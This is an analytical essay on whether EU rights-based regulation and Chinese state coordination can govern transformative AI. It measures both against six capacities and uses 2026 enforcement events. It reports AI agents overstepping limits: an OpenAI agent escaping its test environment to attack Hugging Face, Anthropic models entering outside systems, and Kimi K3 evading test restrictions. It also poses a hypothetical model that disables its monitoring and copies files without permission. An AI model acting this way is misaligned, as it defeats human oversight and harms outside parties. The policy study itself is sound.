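# Whether existing political systems can govern transformative AI

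## The question and the three governing traditions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet done so, but several companies are trying to build systems that would, and governments have begun to ask who should control them and how. Some writers hold that no existing way of governing, whether through rights and law, state direction or markets, has everything needed to govern such systems. Others reply that democracy and markets, with some adaptation, will be enough. The dispute belongs to a young field, which the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines broadly as the study and shaping of the norms, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, develop and use AI.

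### What counts as transformative

The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term to mark out the kind of AI that mattered for its funding, and Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The rough one is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An AI system meets the more detailed one if any of these descriptions fits it:

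- It could do, without human help, all the necessary work of the scientists who develop some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

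Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. He also distinguishes transformative AI from artificial general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, and from superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. A transformative system could lack many human abilities. For example, a system that excelled at little besides forming hypotheses and designing experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify. His surveillance example is awkward for a study of governments because the state would both use and regulate the technology.

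The definition of transformative AI remains loose. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. Anyone who argues that institutions will or will not be ready in time needs at least a rough idea of that change, although a government can need new powers over AI without one.

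Measurements from the autumn of 2026 have made the question practical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models), for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. People still run the research at both companies, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*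 reports METR's caution that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR also attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, and if this AI-driven speed-up continues, institutions that take years to act will have less time to notice a problem and respond.

### Three models, mixed everywhere

The division into three traditions follows Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *Digital Empires*, an excerpt from her 2023 book on technology regulation, Bradford (2024) links a rights-driven model to the European Union, a state-driven model to China and a market-driven model to the United States.

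In the European model, government must steer the digital economy to protect fundamental rights, preserve democratic structures and spread the benefits fairly. Its supporters worry that technology companies understand neither constitutional democracy nor the rights of their users. Critics say the rules are overprotective and point out that few technology giants have come out of Europe. The Chinese government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens communicate. It let private firms grow under lax rules while they carried out surveillance and control on its behalf, and later used antitrust law against the largest, including Alibaba and Tencent. The American model rests on free speech, incentives to innovate and a belief that officials do not understand technology well enough to regulate it. Bradford notes that national security is a standing exception, where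 even believers in the market expect the government to step in.

Her subject was the broader digital economy, including platforms, privacy rules and content moderation. Others soon applied the labels to AI. APCO Worldwide's *Three Approaches to AI Governance* (2023), a consultancy's guide for companies, grouped Britain's light-touch policy with the American approach and treated draft laws in Brazil and Canada as inspired by the European approach. For AI, the three traditions can have slightly broader names. Under rights-based regulation, regulators and courts enforce binding public rules justified by individual rights. Under state coordination, the government directs firms through plans, permits, funding and administrative orders. Market-led governance relies on companies' own policies, competition, liability, insurance and private auditors, with little prior public approval.

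These are ideal types, and every real country mixes them, so a conclusion about market-led governance does not automatically apply to the United States. Bradford acknowledges that markets do not always win in the United States and that the state does not control everything in China. (The legal scholar Huq (2025) questions whether a contest of "three empires" is the right picture.) The United States showed this mixture in 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to compel Anthropic to cut off its latest models for a time. Such an administrative order is typical of state coordination, though the department cited national security and so stayed within Bradford's exception. Meanwhile, the federal government has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards, while California, New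 York and Illinois have passed binding laws (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

### Six capacities

The six capacities below are a working checklist of what governing transformative AI would require, used here to compare the traditions. They are not an established standard, and another author could merge some of them or add more. The philosopher Mathias Risse, for instance, uses three conditions. An earlier paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, derived its list from the distinctive features of a world with superintelligent machines and framed each item as a direction in which policy should shift from wherever it starts.

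- Information: the governor can find out what AI systems are able to do and how fast they are improving. METR got inside Anthropic, but the company held redaction rights and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
- Authority: the governor can make a developer act against its own wishes, as the Commerce Department did in June.
- Speed: the governor can act before the situation has changed. The annual audits that Illinois will require of frontier developers begin in 2028, whereas OpenAI's success rate on short research tasks doubled within seven months.
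- Correction of error: someone can notice a bad decision and reverse it. Elections are the familiar device. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the voter backlash that gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November 2026.
- Restraint on the governor: courts, legislatures or the press can stop whoever controls AI policy from abusing it. A court that can forbid the police to scan every face in a public square provides restraint of this kind.
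- Reach beyond borders: the governor can influence systems that companies build or run abroad. Bradford, in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, finds that each power has its own means of doing so. American influence travels through private companies, Chinese influence through the networks that Chinese firms build abroad, and European influence through rules that firms and governments elsewhere adopt.

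Of the six capacities, information may be the hardest to keep. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators get access only if the companies allow it. The result is capability asymmetry, a gap between what an AI system can do and what its overseers can independently evaluate. This gap weakens the other capacities too, because the power to stop a model is of little use to an official who cannot tell whether the model is dangerous.

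The capacities can also conflict. The June restrictions on Anthropic came quickly and ended within weeks, through informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this sort of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. The government gained speed but gave up some restraint, so a designer cannot simply combine the best features of each tradition.

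### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that existing systems cannot govern transformative AI may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The inventory claim is that no jurisdiction today has all the capacities needed to govern transformative AI. Supporting it would require checking each jurisdiction against an agreed list of capacities, with a stated threshold for each. A single jurisdiction that met every threshold would refute it. This is the easiest claim to establish. It is also the least alarming, because lacking a capacity now does not mean a country cannot develop it. No country had the means to regulate aviation before there were aeroplanes. Even if the claim is true, several jurisdictions together might have all the capacities.

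The impossibility claim is that no tradition could acquire the capacities. A list of present gaps does not support this claim, which requires a reason why a tradition's defining feature rules out some capacity. One example would be proof that any procedure with enough judicial review to restrain a government must be too slow for AI. FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American broker-dealers, looks like market-led governance, but Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that it rests on nearly a century of federal securities law and works under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The market-led tradition therefore did acquire public authority in finance, which is evidence against the impossibility claim, although their article also quotes critics who doubt that FINRA polices its members adequately.

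The impossibility claim can go wrong in two ways even when its premises look sound. First, if a market-led country builds a strong regulator, a critic may reply that it has left the market-led tradition. That makes the claim true by definition, so it no longer bears on what countries can do. Second, a proof that each pure tradition must fail would not cover real countries, which mix the traditions.

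The claim that no jurisdiction will acquire the capacities in time is a forecast. It depends on when AI systems will become dangerous enough to require the capacities and how long the institutions will take to build. Both estimates are disputed. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The same article reports that the consensus, even among people who fear such outcomes, is that they are a few years away. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than the popular extrapolations predict. METR's study might have narrowed the disagreement, but outsiders can't weigh its best evidence because of the redactions.

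The institutional estimate is no firmer. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but he expects it would be very hard to assemble the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a presidential veto. A shock could quickly change how many legislators would support the bill.

The difference between the last two claims matters for policy. If institutions only need more time to catch up, slowing AI development would help. If no tradition can develop the capacities, slowing it would help only if people used the extra years to design a different kind of institution.

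### Regime type, state capacity and choice

Regime type is how a country chooses and constrains its rulers, for example as a democracy or an autocracy. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. The two vary separately, since both democracies and dictatorships can be good or bad at inspecting factories and testing medicines. Bradford's account of China combines them by describing both a state that directs industry and a party that is tightening its political control. If China does restrain its AI companies faster than the United States, the reason could be that its rulers face no competitive elections, or that its administration has more staff and closer contact with firms. A democracy could copy only the administration and remain a democracy. Separating the two explanations requires comparing countries that have the same regime type but different capacity,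 or the reverse. South Korea is useful for this comparison because it is a democracy with a long history of state-directed industry.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that recent American proposals and laws assume a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, which the United States does not have. They attribute this shortage of state capacity to decades of deregulation and narrow statutes. Democracy itself did not require American governments to make those choices.

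A government may also have a capacity and decline to use it. Karen Kornbluh, a critic of the Trump administration, writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that the administration reversed its predecessor's executive order on AI and the progress made on testing. Yet the same administration suspended a frontier developer's models in June. Its general preference for voluntary safeguards therefore looks more like a choice than an inability, and a later president could choose otherwise without changing the constitution. Good evidence that a government has a power would be its past use of that power, or of a similar one in another industry. An unused power counts against the inventory claim, because the jurisdiction does have it. It is less reassuring about timing, because the government may not use it before the danger arrives.

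## Rights-based regulation in the European Union

The European Union has the most developed rights-based regulation of AI. Its central law is *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

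The AI Act is legally a market regulation, though its supporters defend it in terms of rights. Its purpose under Article 1 is to improve the internal market, and most of its duties begin when a product reaches European customers. Frontier developers may therefore use a model for months before most of these duties apply.

### How the Act reaches a frontier developer

The chapter applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission has confirmed in guidance that a company's location makes no difference. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

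The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its measured capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

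Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing (organised attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
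- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Releasing a model under an open licence does not lift these duties.

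The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the European Union's chapter on *General-purpose AI models*, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists, while any other developer of a systemic-risk model must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This part of the European system resembles market-led governance because signatories write their own safety frameworks, which the regulator then judges.

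### What the Commission may do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. These powers form a rough sequence, although the Commission does not have to use every step.

The Commission can first request documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and defines this power broadly. The Commission may ask for source code, for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what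 the evaluators do. METR, by contrast, studied Anthropic with the company's consent and had to accept its redactions.

The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement to issue an interim order keeping a model off the market.

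Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million. Developers can also be fined for refusing information or blocking an evaluation, so they cannot safely hide a breach by refusing to answer. The ceiling for prohibited practices is higher, at 7% or €35 million. On paper, a company that offers an app for making fake nude pictures risks losing a larger share of its revenue than one that neglects the danger of losing control of a frontier model.

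### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

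The legal force of these letters is less clear than some coverage suggests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring one. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading, according to Mondaq. No company seems to have tested whether it could refuse, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later confirmed that the companies had replied.

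Two incidents from the summer then dominated the agenda. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic afterwards reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

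On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

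By early December 2026, no publicly known decision had ordered access to a model, restricted one or fined its provider. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that formal investigations remain possible. Four months is too short to call the lack of fines a failure, especially as the companies were answering the requests. But the stronger powers have not yet been used, and nobody knows how a developer would react to a demand for its weights.

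### What the Omnibus postponed

Just before these powers began, the EU delayed another part of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products already covered by European safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

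According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the explanatory site euaiact.com, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models and added two prohibitions, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. Separately, the original Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

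The delay therefore had little effect on the supervision of frontier developers. It mostly hurt the people whom rights-based regulation is meant to protect, such as job applicants rejected by a program, who must wait for those safeguards until three and a half years after the Act's adoption.

### A model that never leaves California

Suppose a developer trains a model far above the computing threshold and gives access only to its own staff in California, who use it to write code and run experiments. The model then disables its monitoring software and copies files to a server it has no permission to use. No outside company suffers damage.

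The European Union requires providers of models on its market to report serious incidents. It defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the Union market, so the duty does not cover a model used only in an office in California.

Under a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Purely internal use is exempt, except for models with systemic risk. The recital would probably cover the Californian model's use by staff in Dublin but not by staff in San Francisco, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use in the Union. The same recital, which gdpr.blog.hu (2024) quotes, also leaves out models that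 a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before release, and much of a frontier developer's internal work fits that description.

LexisNexis notes that the Commission regards some obligations as applying during development. The clearest example is the duty to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the computing-power threshold, which may apply while a developer is still building a model it plans to sell in Europe. The developer would not have to mention the disabled monitor. An employee could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but a regulator that depends on whistleblowers will miss some incidents.

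The answer changes with small changes in the facts:

| What happens | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? | What would the Commission learn? | What could it order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff in California use the model | Probably not | At most, that a model above the threshold exists | Probably nothing about this model |
| Staff in Dublin use it for ordinary work | Probably | Test results and serious incidents | Access, safeguards or an end to its use in the EU |
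| It escapes and breaks into a European company | Disputed | An incident report if the duties apply, otherwise what the victim or the press reveals | The same orders, if the Commission's reading survives in court |
| The developer offers it to European customers | Yes | Test results, serious incidents and whatever else it requests | Access, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The escape resembles what happened in July. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree and say the Act covers only models already on sale. Hardwareluxx notes that the research exemption does not extend to tests under real-world conditions, which may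 support the Commission's position. A developer would presumably reply that it never chose to run such a test, and no court has yet settled the question.

Even if the Act starts to apply when a model escapes, as the Commission reads it, the duties to evaluate and contain the model would not have applied beforehand, when they could have prevented the escape. An order to withdraw the model from Europe would not stop anyone in California from running it. The Commission's main leverage over the model's developer is indirect. It can ask whether the models that the company does sell in Europe have the same weakness, and fine the company for refusing to answer.

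### The Act against the six capacities

The EU has strong legal powers to obtain information about AI models, but its practical ability to do so is weaker. An authority that may inspect weights and use the same access as an employee could close much of the capability asymmetry between a developer and its overseers, if it has people who know what to look for. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. They supervise every general-purpose model on the European market. The Scientific Panel and outside evaluators add expertise, but Virkkunen's remark about the press suggests that the flow of information was still patchy in November.

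The EU has clear legal authority over models on the market, but politics may limit its use. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same reaction.

The EU's record on speed is mixed. The rules for frontier models became enforceable two years after the Act was adopted, and the AI Office sent its first letters only about three weeks later. But the detailed questions about the incidents went out on 6 November, almost four months after the escape at OpenAI began on 9 July. A company that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Interim measures could be much faster, which would matter most if a dangerous model reached the market.

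The EU can correct some errors without a new law. The Commission can reconsider a model's designation, reopen a closed case when new facts emerge and update the computing threshold. Larger corrections take longer, but the Omnibus shows that European legislators are willing to revise the Act. Critics might say that the legislators postponed safeguards before anyone could find out whether the safeguards worked.

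The system is strongest in the limits it places on the Commission. An accused developer may see the documents that the Commission's findings mention and reply in writing. Its outside lawyers may read confidential files that the developer cannot. The Commission must consider each expert's independence, and it generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. The Court of Justice can review the result. When the Commission consulted on a draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models. Its worry about security is reasonable, because a spy could steal any additional copy of a model's weights. The final rules require experts to maintain security protocols, but still let a single institution investigate a company, decide the case and set the fine.

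### Reach and the Brussels effect

The remaining capacity is reach beyond borders, where the EU has long claimed an advantage. Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread around the world without a treaty. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules. It follows them everywhere if they are the strictest it faces and doing so costs less than making a separate product for each market. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply.

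Frontier models fit this account in one respect. Training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and a developer that runs a safety test for the Commission also learns something about the same model elsewhere. Most of the well-known signatories of the Code are American. The August requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These facts show that foreign developers take the rules seriously enough to sign and answer. They are weaker evidence that the rules changed developers' behavior, because several signatories had their own safety frameworks before the Code existed.

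The EU has limited control over frontier developers because few of them are European. Of the signatories that Lawfare lists, only Mistral AI is. The Commission can exclude a model from the European market, but it cannot send inspectors to most of the laboratories or stop a training run. Even a developer that cannot afford to build a separate product for Europe can release its model there late or not at all. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission had no power to insist at the time, so the episode shows how little a request from Brussels achieves without legal force, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a formal demand today. The hardest case for the EU may be a developer with no European business. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that offshore developers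 of open models face no meaningful consequences for ignoring Brussels, and once such a developer publishes its weights, nobody can recall every copy.

Both sides are right, but about different stages of a model's development and sale. Control over access to the European market gives the EU real influence over models that companies want to sell there, but little over what a developer does before a sale or without one. The stage before sale is becoming more important as companies such as Anthropic use their own models to speed up development of the next generation. A developer could gain most of the benefit of a very capable model, and run most of the risk, before any European customer saw it.

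Duties under rights-based regulation can begin before the point of sale. Legislators could attach them to training or internal use, just as they license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens whether or not those laboratories sell anything. The EU has chosen not to do this, and it could reverse that choice for developers on European soil by changing its law. To reach developers in California, it would also need either cooperation from the United States or a willingness to close its market over conduct that took place entirely abroad.

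## State coordination in China and South Korea

China regulates companies on its own soil that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, whereas the European Union mostly regulates frontier models that companies build elsewhere. The Chinese government can therefore put pressure on a developer through its managers and data centres as well as its customers. Supporters of this system usually argue that the state can act fast and, if necessary, stop a dangerous project. South Korea also directs its technology industry but is a democracy, so comparing the two countries helps to show how much of that power depends on one-party rule.

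China has no single AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the government was still speeding up work on one. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a collection of laws, regulations and mandatory standards, each covering a different kind of technology or service. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law gives these rules a common basis by directing the state to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision.

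### Filing, labels and companions

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a Communist Party commission. It began with narrow rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, lists regulations on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The algorithm rules introduced a system of filing with the CAC, and the generative AI rules extended it to chatbots and similar services.

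In China, a company must have a generative AI service assessed and filed before releasing it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company applies through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national office completes the filing. An app that only calls a model already on file needs just local registration. Once the service is live, it must display the model's name and filing number.

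By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies. They also cover only successful filings, so they do not show how often the CAC turns a company away or makes it change its product.

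The regulator can take down services that skip the filing, and Chambers notes that app stores must check compliance before listing a product. The founder of one companion app, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of a national clean-up had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Other campaigns enforce the labelling rules, which require providers to mark AI-generated material both visibly and with hidden identifiers in the file. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes action against those who left out the labels and against people who used AI to impersonate public figures in live sales broadcasts.

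China's newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. Five agencies, including the police ministry and the economic planner, published the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Article 8 bans content that encourages or glorifies self-harm or suicide (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave. A companion service must also undergo a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) once it reaches a threshold such as one million registered users (Chambers).

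Some of these rules protect people in ways similar to European regulation, while others protect the Chinese Communist Party. The 2023 rules require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid content the authorities prohibit. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements now shape how developers design and operate AI systems, as well as what appears in the media and on online platforms.

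These measures do little about severe risks from frontier models, because filing depends on a service's public influence, not on what its model can do. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public, so a model that could plan a cyberattack needs no approval while only its developer's staff use it. The European Union has nearly the same gap, but China could close its own more easily because the laboratories are within its jurisdiction.

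### Rules for losing control

China's official documents discuss severe risks. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, traces the subject to a safety framework that experts drew up under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.

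A May 2026 policy from the CAC, the planner and the industry ministry is more practical. It covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It calls for developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, and for users to keep the final decision. The government is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first in the world.

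These texts vary in legal force, and the frameworks are not statutes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the ethical guidance for AI applications that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in May does not impose statutory requirements either. State-backed testing has concentrated on ordinary faults. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes an official benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

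On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI, from data and computing power to use. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under relaxed rules. iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) called the plan one of the most comprehensive in the world, though it was still only a plan. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* cites Bloomberg's interpretation that China is seeking a balance while recognising that AI could escape control or help cyberattackers.

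### The planner's priorities

The NDRC's main job is economic development, and Chinese policy has treated AI primarily as a source of growth. CERRE traces this policy from a 2017 plan, under which China was to match the world's best AI by 2020, put AI at the centre of its economic transformation by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. In August 2025 the "AI+" initiative shifted the emphasis towards spreading AI through industry, agriculture and services. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 incorporated that initiative, along with commitments to build energy supply and computing infrastructure.

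Companies compete under these plans, but the state sets the goals. CERRE describes private firms as instruments of policy, which the government gives more freedom when it wants growth and less when it wants control. It also considers risk regulation "subsidiary" in Chinese AI policy. CERRE wrote this before the November announcement, but the targets and spending are still much further along than the safety standards.

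### Could Beijing stop a project?

The best evidence that China's government could govern transformative AI comes from 2023. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules for generative AI, according to The Tribune, and released several major products after the rules took effect in August. Few governments could hold back an industry's most promising product for that long. The antitrust campaign against Alibaba and Tencent also suggests that size does not protect a Chinese company from its government.

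But the companies only delayed releasing their models, and presumably went on training and testing them while they waited. The July clean-up shows that the CAC can remove products in large numbers, though deleting an app is much easier than halting a training run at a company that the government hopes will lead the world. These cases make it plausible that the state could stop the development of a frontier model, but none of them shows it doing so.

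The Chinese government would also have to be willing to act. In September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's longer version of the Reuters report. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering". A government that suspects a trap may refuse a joint slowdown but still stop a domestic project it fears. The party has a strong motive to do so, because an AI system that sought power would threaten its monopoly. But until officials believe that a particular system is dangerous, the plans push them to build faster.

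The most serious doubt about China's system is whether its leaders would learn of a dangerous AI incident in time. Critics of one-party states argue that subordinates hide bad news because they expect to be punished for delivering it, and that censorship silences journalists who might otherwise report it. The usual example is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Applying the argument to AI remains an inference, because there is no well-documented case of a Chinese developer or official concealing a dangerous incident with a frontier model. The lack of cases is only weak evidence against concealment, since successful concealment would leave little trace. Open societies also have this problem to some extent, as the European Commission learned of some American incidents only from the press.

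China's preference for open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, partly makes up for its lack of a free press. Researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Chinese censors cannot stop foreign laboratories from discovering such behaviour, but these laboratories can test a model only after its release, when nobody can recall it.

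China also has no independent body that can challenge the state when it makes a mistake. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Mathias Risse grants that China has wide reach and technological power but sees no real commitment to rights. He points out that its data laws bind companies in their dealings with citizens but preserve the state's own access without meaningful independent oversight, and he finds no region of China where institutions can check the party's authority over digital systems. A company would have little recourse if the government stopped its project for a bad reason, as would citizens who wanted the government to stop a project it favoured.

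A government can act quickly without giving up court review, though defenders of central control may argue otherwise. Review slows a government down only if it has to come first. A regulator can act at once and let a court review the decision afterwards, as the European Commission can with its interim orders.
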